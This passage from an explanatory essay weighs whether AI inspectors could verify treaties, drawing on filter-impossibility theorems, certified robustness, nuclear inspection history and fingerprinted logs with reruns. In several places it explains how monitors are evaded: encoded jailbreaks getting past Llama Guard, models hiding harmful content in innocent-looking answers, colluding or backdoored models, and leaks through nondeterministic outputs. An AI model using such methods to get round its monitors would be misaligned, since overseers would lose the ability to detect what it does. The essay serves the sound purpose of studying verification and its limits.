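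The formal version of the theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a million-step puzzle would defeat a filter limited to well under a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter with a tenth of the model's running time. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far when it extends the result to any safety system with fewer resources than the model.

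The theorem also shows only that some models defeat filters this way. The model has to carry out the fourth step, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, as in 2016, when thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. A cruder version of the attack already works on real systems. When Ball and colleagues put known jailbreaks into simple codes, the share that got past one version of Llama Guard rose from 34 percent to between 66 and 88 percent.

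### Does an inspection meet the assumptions?

The theorem about requests does not rule out the inspector in the example of the million jobs, because that inspector reads the model's answer as well as the request. In the proof, the answer is openly harmful, but the filter checks only the request. A request for a poem that produced a plan for an influence campaign would look very odd to an inspector that reads both.

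Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The model hides harmful content inside an innocent-looking answer, under a lock that no filter can open in a feasible time. The harm appears only when someone or something outside opens the lock. But a state that wants the content must be able to open it too, and a lock that would stop any inspector would also stop the state, unless the state has a key.

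The inspector's position is much worse if the attacker and the model share a secret key. Ball and colleagues prove that no filter running in feasible time can then recognise the harmful requests. They also discuss earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues, in which a model encrypts its answers for a user who can decode them. A state could combine the two ideas in a model that hides a weapons plan in apparent travel advice for officials who hold the key. No matter how capable the inspector was, it would miss the plan if it had only the text.

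Such a model has to collude with the state. If an agreement allows only approved models and checks their fingerprints, the state would first have to get the colluding model approved. The collusion would then be a backdoor, which even an examiner with the weights might miss. With an honest model, the state would have to ask for coded answers in the request itself, where the inspector can read the instruction.

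The easiest assumption to avoid is that the filter has less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues assume this because a filter as strong as the model could replace it, and because someone would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Only the second reason applies to a treaty. The inspecting party wants a verdict, not the data centre's work, so it doesn't need to keep the inspector small.

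Sampling also makes a strong inspector practical. A filter has to handle every request without keeping users waiting, but the inspector in the example reads only 3,000 of 1,000,000 records and could take days. It could spend about 333 times a job's computation on each record before the inspection used as much computation as all the jobs. A puzzle that the model solved during a job can't need more time than the job took. Since the theorem assumes that everyone knows how the innocent requests are generated, the inspector could try to unpack every record in its sample.

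An inspector can also have powers that a filter lacks. If it holds the approved model's weights, it can rerun a job and check that the answer matches the recorded one. It can also demand the key to any encoded material and treat a refusal as a violation. That rule would stop crude codes, but it would burden honest data centres, which routinely handle encrypted customer files and compressed data. It would not stop a message hidden in an ordinary-looking poem, because the inspector would not know to ask for a key.

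Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its weights and architecture, and that government auditors should have such access. Their work can be read as advice on what an inspector needs, most of which a treaty could grant.

### A guarantee made from noise

A classifier has *certified robustness* on an input if somebody can prove that no change to the input smaller than a stated size will alter the classifier's answer. The proof holds even against an attacker with white-box access and unlimited rehearsal.

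The method that works for large networks is *randomized smoothing*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any image classifier and add random noise to every number in the picture, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They repeat this many times, classify each noisy copy, and let the majority decide. With two possible answers, if the base classifier gives the winning answer on at least a fraction p of noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

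R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority's decision. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a fraction p of its area to the left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and when an attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud shifts. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and lies straight across the attacker's path, with 99 percent of the cloud on the near side. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16 units, from the cloud's centre, and the majority changes only when the centre reaches it. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it holds however large or poorly understood the network is. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from p alone.

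Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 1.16, an attacker could change 100 values by about 30 steps each on the usual 255-step scale, or all 150,528 values in a photograph by less than one step each.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each photograph, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1 percent chance that the certificate was wrong. On the ImageNet collection, which has a thousand categories, their classifier was both correct and certified for 49 percent of test images at a distance of 0.5, and for 12 percent at a distance of 3.

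### From pixels to logs

A certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input. If the inspector correctly flags a record, it will also flag everything within distance R of that record. But the inspected party can write a record of the same violation that falls outside that distance. A propaganda job disguised as market research, for example, may differ from the plain version in nearly every word. A programmer can also rename every variable in a program and reorder its parts without affecting what it does. Small changes, meanwhile, can matter a great deal, since changing a single setting may turn a harmless test into a forbidden training run.

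Bell-curve noise also has no clear meaning for tokens, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, so researchers delete, mask or replace tokens at random and count the edits an attacker would need. *RS-Del* (2023) did this for malware detectors, with certificates that count the bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes. It is the certified system closest to an inspector that judges programs, but someone who rewrites a program can easily change more bytes than the small number a certificate covers.

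For language models, the certified distances are tiny. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a detector of harmful requests from GPT-4o and ran it on a million noisy copies of each of 50 short requests. They could certify its answer against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. That distance could hardly have been much larger for requests this short, because they estimate that about three changes are enough to remove the harmful meaning altogether.

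Longer texts should tolerate more changes before losing their meaning, but certified robustness did not rise to match. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated number of changes that the meaning could survive rose to 14.6, while the number that a detector built on Llama-3-8B was certified to withstand reached only 6.6. Data-centre records will often be much longer than these repeated requests.

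The detectors also needed a very low threshold for flagging requests. Each noisy copy received a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), and the detector flagged a request if the average exceeded 0.000046. One copy in about 22,000 with the top score would be enough. In the configurations where Chen and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.1, the certified distance fell to zero. They had set the low threshold using harmless chat requests, and an inspector using it might raise many false alarms on real logs full of security work and political writing.

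Work on guarantees continues. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that applies to any smoothing defence of the same general type. But *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from March, found that guarantees mostly cover single components, such as the image encoder, and that certifying how a whole model follows instructions remains difficult.

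A newer approach certifies an error rate instead of a distance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a way to find instructions for a judging model that keep its share of missed attacks below a limit the user sets, with a statistical guarantee. This looks closer to what a treaty needs, since the parties could write the limit into the agreement. But the guarantee depends on a fixed sample of attacks, and the paper warns that the method does not replace monitoring when attackers adapt, which an inspected party would do if it rehearsed.

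### Could a broader theorem cover every inspector?

Some impossibility results hold however much computing power the checker has. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply this reasoning to language models that can produce any finite text. They prove that an error-free guard for a rule exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks that rule. For a rule such as "this program must never perform a harmful action", no such algorithm exists, and a guard that blocks every forbidden program must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

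An inspector can often avoid this problem by asking what a program has already done. Nobody has a general method for deciding whether a program will ever do something forbidden, but an inspector can find out whether a finished run did so by running it again, provided that the rule defines the forbidden actions exactly. Amer and colleagues list programs with a known time limit and texts of limited length among the cases where perfect enforcement remains possible. For limited texts, a perfect guard exists in principle, as a complete table of right answers, but this helps little because nobody can write the table. When the question is about what a text means, the parties may not even agree on the right answers.

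The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many texts and still be right about nearly all the texts it sees in practice. Amer and colleagues add that this is little protection when an adversary chooses the texts. If a fraction α of uses is hostile, each hostile use succeeds with probability σ (not the noise level here), and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however small the average error on ordinary texts.

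*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) makes the broader claim that for any checker there is some truth it cannot verify. That truth may have nothing to do with a treaty, though, and the paper describes the limit as similar to the one humans face, so it would count equally against human inspectors. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several such limits in support of its title, but they too come with conditions, such as "sufficiently expressive systems" or an "efficient" filter. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved that an evaluator can't judge differences it can't perceive, but also that if the evaluator compares channels, a system that controls one of them can hide only what the others don't reveal.

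As of November 2026, the proofs rule out robustness for three kinds of inspector: one that reads only requests and has far too little computing power, one that reads only the text of a model colluding with the state, and one that must apply an undecidable rule without error to texts of any length. They don't cover an inspector that can match the job's computing power, hold the model's weights, rerun the work and penalise a refusal to explain it, but nobody has proved that such an inspector would be robust either. Interactive proofs, a tool from cryptography, let a weak checker catch a much stronger party in a false statement, but only if someone can first write the statement down exactly.

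## How did earlier inspectors cope with staged evidence?

Nuclear inspectors have never had proof that the other side could not fool them. The inspected governments decided which sites to declare and controlled much of what happened during a visit. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host usually escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel and provided some of their equipment (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors found ways to work under these conditions, but some of their methods depend on physical properties that a text file lacks.

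### Muffled explosions

A nuclear device exploded in tightly packed rock crushes and cracks the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation calculated that the same device, exploded in a large underground cavity, might produce a signal about 300 times weaker at distant seismographs. The hot gas would spread out before it reached the walls and press on them too weakly to break them, so the rock would give slightly and spring back. Seismologists call this way of hiding a test *decoupling*.

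The cavity has to be very large. *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and colleagues, 1960) used a specification from the Geneva test-ban talks of 70 cubic metres of space for each ton of explosive energy. A one-kiloton test would need 70,000 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 51 metres across.

The United States tried the method in 1966 in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. An earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion had left a cavity about 17 metres in radius, and the Sterling test set off a 0.38-kiloton device inside it. The signal was roughly 70 times weaker than a tightly packed device would have produced. This was well short of the Geneva figure of 300, but the cavity had only about three-quarters of the volume that figure required. The first analysis found that the signal's frequencies did not fit the theory. *Sterling revisited*,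 a later study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, traced the mismatch to noise in the records and found near-perfect agreement with the theory.

Decoupling mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and a muffled test would look like one of the many small earthquakes. Negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying it would risk, not seismologists' calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left underground tests out.

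The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions and allow on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force. Its sensor network operates anyway, and Baker notes that it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. According to Robert Floyd (2026), who heads the treaty's organisation, the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. If an underground cavity muffled the signal by a factor of 70, a 35-kiloton test might fall below that limit. But the cavity would have to be about 167 metres across, and the tester would have to dig it and dispose of the rock or brine without satellites detecting the work.

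The problem remains unsolved for small tests. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States accused China of a decoupled test on 22 June 2020, and that China called the accusation "groundless". Floyd said that the sensors had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. By mid-February no other government had confirmed the accusation, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) from PISM, a Polish research institute. The United States has since exploded conventional charges in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled test looks like, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

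### Two missiles that looked alike

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages and travelled in closed canisters, so the Soviet Union might have hidden an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

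The SS-20 missile carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a missile's canister. American inspectors could tell which missile was inside by measuring these neutrons from outside, without opening the canister or learning much about the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites this as a verification problem that needed an inventive technical solution.

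To defeat the measurement, the Soviet Union would have had to remove two of the SS-20's three warheads or shield them inside a canister with little spare room. Removing them would have helped the missile pass but made it much less useful. The compatibility condition from the AI case therefore helped the inspectors, because the disguise would have sacrificed much of the capability it was meant to protect.

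The inspectors also had to make sure that new SS-20s did not leave the factory. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the vehicles leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

The monitors at Votkinsk could not enter the plant. Baker explains that they relied on a fence with sensors and a few guarded exits, called portals. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a portal, with advance notice. The monitors looked at it, measured or weighed it, and X-rayed it if necessary. They didn't need to read the factory's paperwork or know what happened inside, because any missile leaving the plant had to go through a portal or cross the fence.

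The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Russia denied the charge. Inspections had ended years earlier, and Baker tentatively concludes that American satellites and other national means of monitoring had been adequate to detect the violation.

### Rules against hiding the signal

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use back to its engineers. The other side can pick up these signals, called telemetry, and work out how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. Because the engineers need accurate data themselves, encrypting the broadcast is much easier than filling it with false numbers.

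SALT II, a treaty signed in 1979 but never ratified, prohibited encrypting telemetry only where this would impede verification, and the two governments then argued about when it did. START I was much stricter. According to Baker, it banned encrypting the data, jamming the other side's receivers, sending the data in a narrow beam, and storing it in a capsule that falls to the ground. It also banned "any activity that denies full access to telemetric information", though each side could encrypt or encapsulate its data on eleven flights a year.

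A rule like this makes encrypting a missile's broadcast a violation in itself, so the inspecting party can prove a breach without finding out what the hidden numbers were. Without the rule, the encryption would only be a reason for suspicion, since the missile may be legal.

START I expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, let inspectors count the warheads on missiles directly, and the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, later wrote that telemetry was no longer needed for verification. Some senators insisted on it anyway. New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals. In October the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

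### Forty real weapons and thirty-two fakes

The most direct experiment on staged evidence was Field Test FT-34, which took place in the summer and autumn of 1967. It was part of Project CLOUD GAP, which the Defense Department and the arms control agency had run together since 1963. The United States had proposed that both superpowers destroy nuclear weapons and hand over the uranium for peaceful use. The Soviet Union had rejected such offers, but American officials wanted to know whether inspectors could tell that the weapons were real, and how many secrets they would learn in the process.

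The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports a test in which the organisers mixed 40 nuclear weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes and moved them in four identical batches through four working weapons plants. The inspectors were 26 men, nearly all serving officers with some training in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked in teams of two or four and examined the weapons at four levels of access, each adding to the one below. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

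| Access | What it added | Fakes caught | Real weapons called fake | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Outside view, size and weight | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Second | View through open hatches, Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Third | Photographs, neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| Highest | X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 |

The last column counts secrets exposed at every stage of the process, not only while the inspectors examined the weapons. Team size made little difference, and no team identified all 18 objects in a batch correctly.

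These percentages depend on the fakes that the organisers chose. They had designed three types to fail at the second, third and highest levels, and a fourth, made from a training warhead for the Hawk missile, to pass every time. By their own reckoning, then, perfect inspectors would have caught only 75 percent at the highest level. The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain. The conflict between detection and secrecy would probably have remained with different fakes, and it is why later designers worked on information barriers.

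Inspectors did much worse in the laboratory. They watched or carried out analyses of the uranium and plutonium from the weapons, and of some specially prepared samples, using the host's equipment. The host's staff had tampered with 187 of the 504 operations, for example by adjusting an instrument from another room so that uranium seemed more highly enriched than it was. The inspectors caught seven of the 187, or about 4 percent.

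The inspectors caught most of the seven deceptions by luck. In three cases, a doctored instrument malfunctioned and showed far less iron than the inspectors could see in the sample. In another, a technician who didn't know about the deception mentioned in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed a part overnight. The organisers then repaired the instrument and briefed the technicians better. Finally, three professional scientists from the laboratory's own contractor, who knew the techniques thoroughly, repeated the work and caught none of 12 deceptions.

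In the exercises with specially prepared uranium, the inspectors kept custody of the samples, so the host could not swap them on the way to the laboratory. That didn't help, because the host controlled the instruments. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory. An AI inspector could fail similarly if it received authentic records but ran on a computer that the inspected party could alter.

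The host's staff also improved with practice, and their failures had no consequences because this was a trial. In a real inspection, the first malfunction might have exposed them. A state that rehearses against a copy of an AI inspector can practice and fail without consequences, as the staff did in the 1967 trial, and then use what it learned in the real inspection.

Specialists who reviewed the trial agreed that a host could probably exaggerate the amount of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, by about 5 percent, but that skilled analysts would notice anything larger. Inspectors may still be useful if they are wrong about nearly every small deception, provided that large ones are hard to hide.

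### Iraq in 1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, barred Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear sites Iraq declared and checked Iraq's accounts of the nuclear material there. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations demanded access to any site. In June, inspectors photographed trucks speeding away with large machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September, another team found documents on weapon design and was surrounded in a car park for four days because it refused to give them back.

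The earlier inspectors in Iraq missed the violation because it was outside the declared sites they examined, not because they misread what they saw. Baker writes that the IAEA's agreements with states were not designed to find secret facilities, and that Iran, Libya and Syria also built such facilities without the inspectors noticing. The negotiators had assumed, among other things, that national intelligence agencies would find any secret facilities.

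The IAEA responded with a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to adopt. It requires them to declare more buildings and activities, and it lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and take samples from surfaces to test for traces of uranium. Such samples revealed undeclared nuclear activity at three places in Iran. The work is still slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both the protocol and the earlier agreement. It also still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies about where to look.

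### Do the methods work on digital evidence?

Neutron counts and the size of a cavity are hard to fake because they are tied to the violation itself. Large-scale AI training has similar physical signs. Ten thousand chips that draw 700 watts each need seven megawatts of power, whatever their owner says they are doing, and a larger training run needs more chips or more time. But inspectors can't use this method to determine a job's purpose, which barely affects what the chips do. Scale also gives them less help, because a cavity for a thousand-kiloton explosion needs a thousand times the volume of a cavity for one kiloton, while disguising a thousand forbidden requests may take little more effort than disguising one.

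A ban on concealment is easier to transfer to AI inspection. An agreement could require readable logs and forbid encoded requests or answers, as START I did for telemetry, with a quota of exceptions for legitimate secrets. Such a ban would be new for a multilateral treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms-control treaties and found seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The ban would also catch only concealment that inspectors can recognize. Anyone who receives encrypted telemetry can see that it is encrypted, but a propaganda order written as market research looks like an ordinary log entry.

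Comparing independent sources forces a cheat to keep several stories consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, to shield hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged to have very likely been a reactor. A data centre's power bills, chip purchases and network traffic can similarly expose a false log if somebody other than the inspected party records them. They can confirm when a job ran and how large it was. But if the cheat disguises the wording of the request, every source will record the disguised version.

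The comparison also has to be precise enough. FT-34's inspectors tried to match the weight of the weapons going in with that of the material coming out, and were off by up to 800 pounds. That was about 3 percent of a batch's weight, but equal to 93 percent of the uranium and plutonium recovered from it. Similarly, if inspectors know a data centre's total computing only to within 3 percent, its operator could hide a forbidden job using much less than 3 percent of the total.

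Short notice works because physical evidence takes time to remove and often leaves traces. One FT-34 team found a speck of radioactive material in a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and analysing it revealed a classified fact. A data centre can delete a log in seconds and may leave nothing to find, so even an hour's warning could be too long. Inspectors can still surprise the state with their choice of records, as in the example of the million jobs, but the state can counter this by disguising every forbidden job in advance.

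### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties. Baker reports no known major failure of the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement: agreements against acquiring nuclear weapons, agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit them, and bans on testing them. The record is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under these systems, and successful cheating might still be secret.

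Baker then takes the likely objections to AI verification one at a time and asks whether nuclear negotiators overcame something as difficult. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which is a precedent for states that worry about revealing the locations of their data centres. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting AI chips would cost no more than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

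These conclusions apply to rules on training large models with specialised chips, enforced by mechanisms built into the chips. They also depend on preparations that nobody had completed when Baker wrote, especially secure and affordable ways to check the hardware without exposing its users' secrets. Baker acknowledges that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips, and does not argue that inspectors could judge what a model's output is for.

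Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, stress the limits of the analogy with nuclear verification, which rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. They argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI chips with the nerve agent sarin. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997.

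Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Baker asks whether states can count chips and check their use, and the nuclear record suggests they can, with qualifications. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether anyone can measure how dangerous a system is, and the record offers little help with that. An AI inspector would mostly handle semantic questions, which are closer to the second problem. The precedents therefore give more reason to trust the equipment around the inspector than the inspector's own judgement.

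Daley raises a different objection, about motives. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A state that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has less reason to accept monitoring, however well it works.

Baker also notes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, and suggests that states could start with limited AI verification and extend it as they gain experience, as the IAEA did after Iraq. But the IAEA learned of its failure because Iraq lost a war and outsiders searched the country. The makers of an AI inspector that works on sealed evidence might never learn that it had failed.

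## Can the evidence be fixed before the inspector reads it?

The case against AI inspectors assumes that the inspected party controls the data. In the example of the million jobs, commitments limit this control, but a commitment locks in false records as well as true ones. If the state computes the fingerprints itself at the end of the month, it can invent a million innocent records and commit to those. Equipment that the state can't secretly alter needs to compute the fingerprints from the real traffic while the jobs run.

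Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how the evidence might be fixed before the inspector reads it. Cankaya asked readers to find faults in the draft, and several readers found some.

### One job, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose job 412,007 is one of the thousand forbidden jobs. An official wants an approved model to write posts that will influence a foreign election, and words the request as market research.

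The request reaches the servers through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, divides the data into groups and computes a fingerprint of each. It doesn't interpret the content or separate one job from the next, because a simple device is easier to check and harder to hack. Only the fingerprints go to the inspecting party. Each side records their arrival times itself, because a tap that added its own timestamps could be used to hide a message in the last digits.

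The inspecting party supplies the tap, so the state needs to know that it sends out only fingerprints of the traffic. To check this, the state uses a splitter made of fused glass fibres to get a copy of the tap's output, and recomputes every fingerprint from its own copy of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes this in detail for a gateway that handles all of a data centre's outside traffic.

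Their gateway also has to stop the state from hiding messages in the technical fields of network packets, some of which normally contain random numbers. It overwrites those fields with numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a random number before learning the other's, and they then combine the two, so neither side can choose the result.

The state keeps the full data and writes a manifest listing which fingerprints belong to which job. Later, the inspecting party draws its random sample and sends the chosen fingerprints over a one-way link to a sealed computer room at the data centre. For each job in the sample, the state must hand over the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the job.

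Computers in the room check the data against the fingerprints, then reassemble the request and the answer. They rerun the approved model on the request and compare the result with the recorded answer. The machine that does the rerun never receives the recorded answer, so it can't pass the test by copying it. The AI inspector reads the job and judges its purpose only after these checks. Each side has its own computers in the room, and a verdict leaves the room only if both sides' computers agree.

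The check can fail before the inspector reads anything. If the data are missing or don't match their fingerprint, the state has failed outright. If a rerun gives a different answer, the state may have lied about the job or a machine may have malfunctioned. The working paper calls for an investigation in that case, and also when the two sides' computers disagree.

### What the state can no longer do

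Once the tap has fingerprinted the traffic, the state can't edit job 412,007 or claim to have lost the record. It also can't show only its clean records, because the inspecting party chooses the sample after the state has committed to all of them.

The rerun prevents a different deception, in which the state sends invented conversations through the tap while its chips do something else. Each recorded answer has to be the one that the approved model gives to the recorded request.

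But job 412,007 passes all these checks. The official did send that request, the model did write that answer, and the rerun reproduces it. The disguise was in the text from the start, so the AI inspector still has to detect it.

The state is still in a worse position than the objection assumed, because it has to disguise every forbidden job before running it, without knowing which ones the inspecting party will sample.

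The state could also do forbidden work without sending the results through the tap. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to stop results from leaving, and acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent hidden work. Blocking results strongly restricts a hidden training run, which produces a huge file of weights. It is much less effective if the useful result is a single yes or no, which the state might signal by faking a hardware failure at a chosen moment.

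The gateway also has to be the only way for information to leave the building. Radio signals, power lines and even heat can carry small amounts of information, so the design depends on physical monitoring that it doesn't provide. The gateway still needed testing in hardware when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026.

### Why the same job can give two answers

A rerun is a clean test only if an honest job gives exactly the same result twice. On AI chips it often doesn't, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

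AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and the *batch size* (how many jobs the server processes together). Changing the order usually changes the result only slightly. In models that turn text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured shifts of about 0.0000001 in a high-precision format but up to 0.03 in one 8-bit format.

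A tiny shift can change which token a language model picks next when two candidates are nearly equal, and the rest of the answer then follows from that different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

This helps a cheating state in two ways. The state can blame the chips if it is caught with a false record, and it can hide messages in small variations that a tolerant inspector has to accept. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large cluster could leak tens of megabits per second this way, even if the inspecting party used good statistical checks. That is far more than any other leak they expect to remain.

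Engineers can make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), an early version of this approach reduced a system's output by about 20 percent, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. The method in *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text in the ordinary way, checks it using a fixed order of addition, and discards any tokens that differ before the user receives them.

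Cankaya argues that most operators don't need to change anything, because the results only look random. Two cards of the same model gave identical results under the same conditions, even in different companies' data centres. The one source of true randomness in these experiments was a type of operation in which parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish, and it appeared only in some models with weights compressed to integers. Otherwise, an inspecting party can reproduce a job exactly if the state records five things:

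- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the system is running, and recording it takes one number per step. The content of the neighbouring jobs made no difference in any experiment, so the inspecting party can rerun one customer's job without the others.

The rerun doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates several Nvidia chips, including every rounding step. In a test on one part of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

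Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 jobs of typical length on a large model would take about three top-end server processors one day, or at least thirty with the overhead of imitating the AI chip. At the slower rate, a single processor could rerun the example's monthly sample of 3,000 jobs in about a month. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead much higher, at about 10,000 times. If that is right, the inspecting party would probably have to use real chips for all but the smallest samples.

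Exact reruns could also expose hidden work. If the state adds unreported jobs to a batch, the batch size changes, which may change the rounding in the jobs it did report. Software that always adds numbers in the same order would make reruns easier but remove this clue, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves it. The clue may still be missing for long inputs, because in these tests the batch size stopped affecting how a model processed its input once the input was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

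Cankaya's experiments covered only models answering requests on Nvidia chips, not training. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that one unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact rerun, and that any update might introduce one. Honest operators would then have a reason to move their work off the monitored machines. Cankaya replied that the common programs for running models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for answering requests but not for training, which remains the harder problem.

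### Accepting a near match

An inspecting party can also tolerate small differences and measure whether there are too many. Karvonen and colleagues do this by having both sides use the same random numbers. For each candidate token i, the software calculates

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is a random number and T sets how much chance affects the choice. The token with the highest total wins. If both sides know the random numbers, they can disagree only when the leading totals are very close. Rounding might reverse 7.310 and 7.309, but it won't reverse 7.3 and 5.1.

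In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, the method detected almost perfectly whether an operator had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Small deviations were harder to detect when the operator could use different types of chip, because honest results then varied more.

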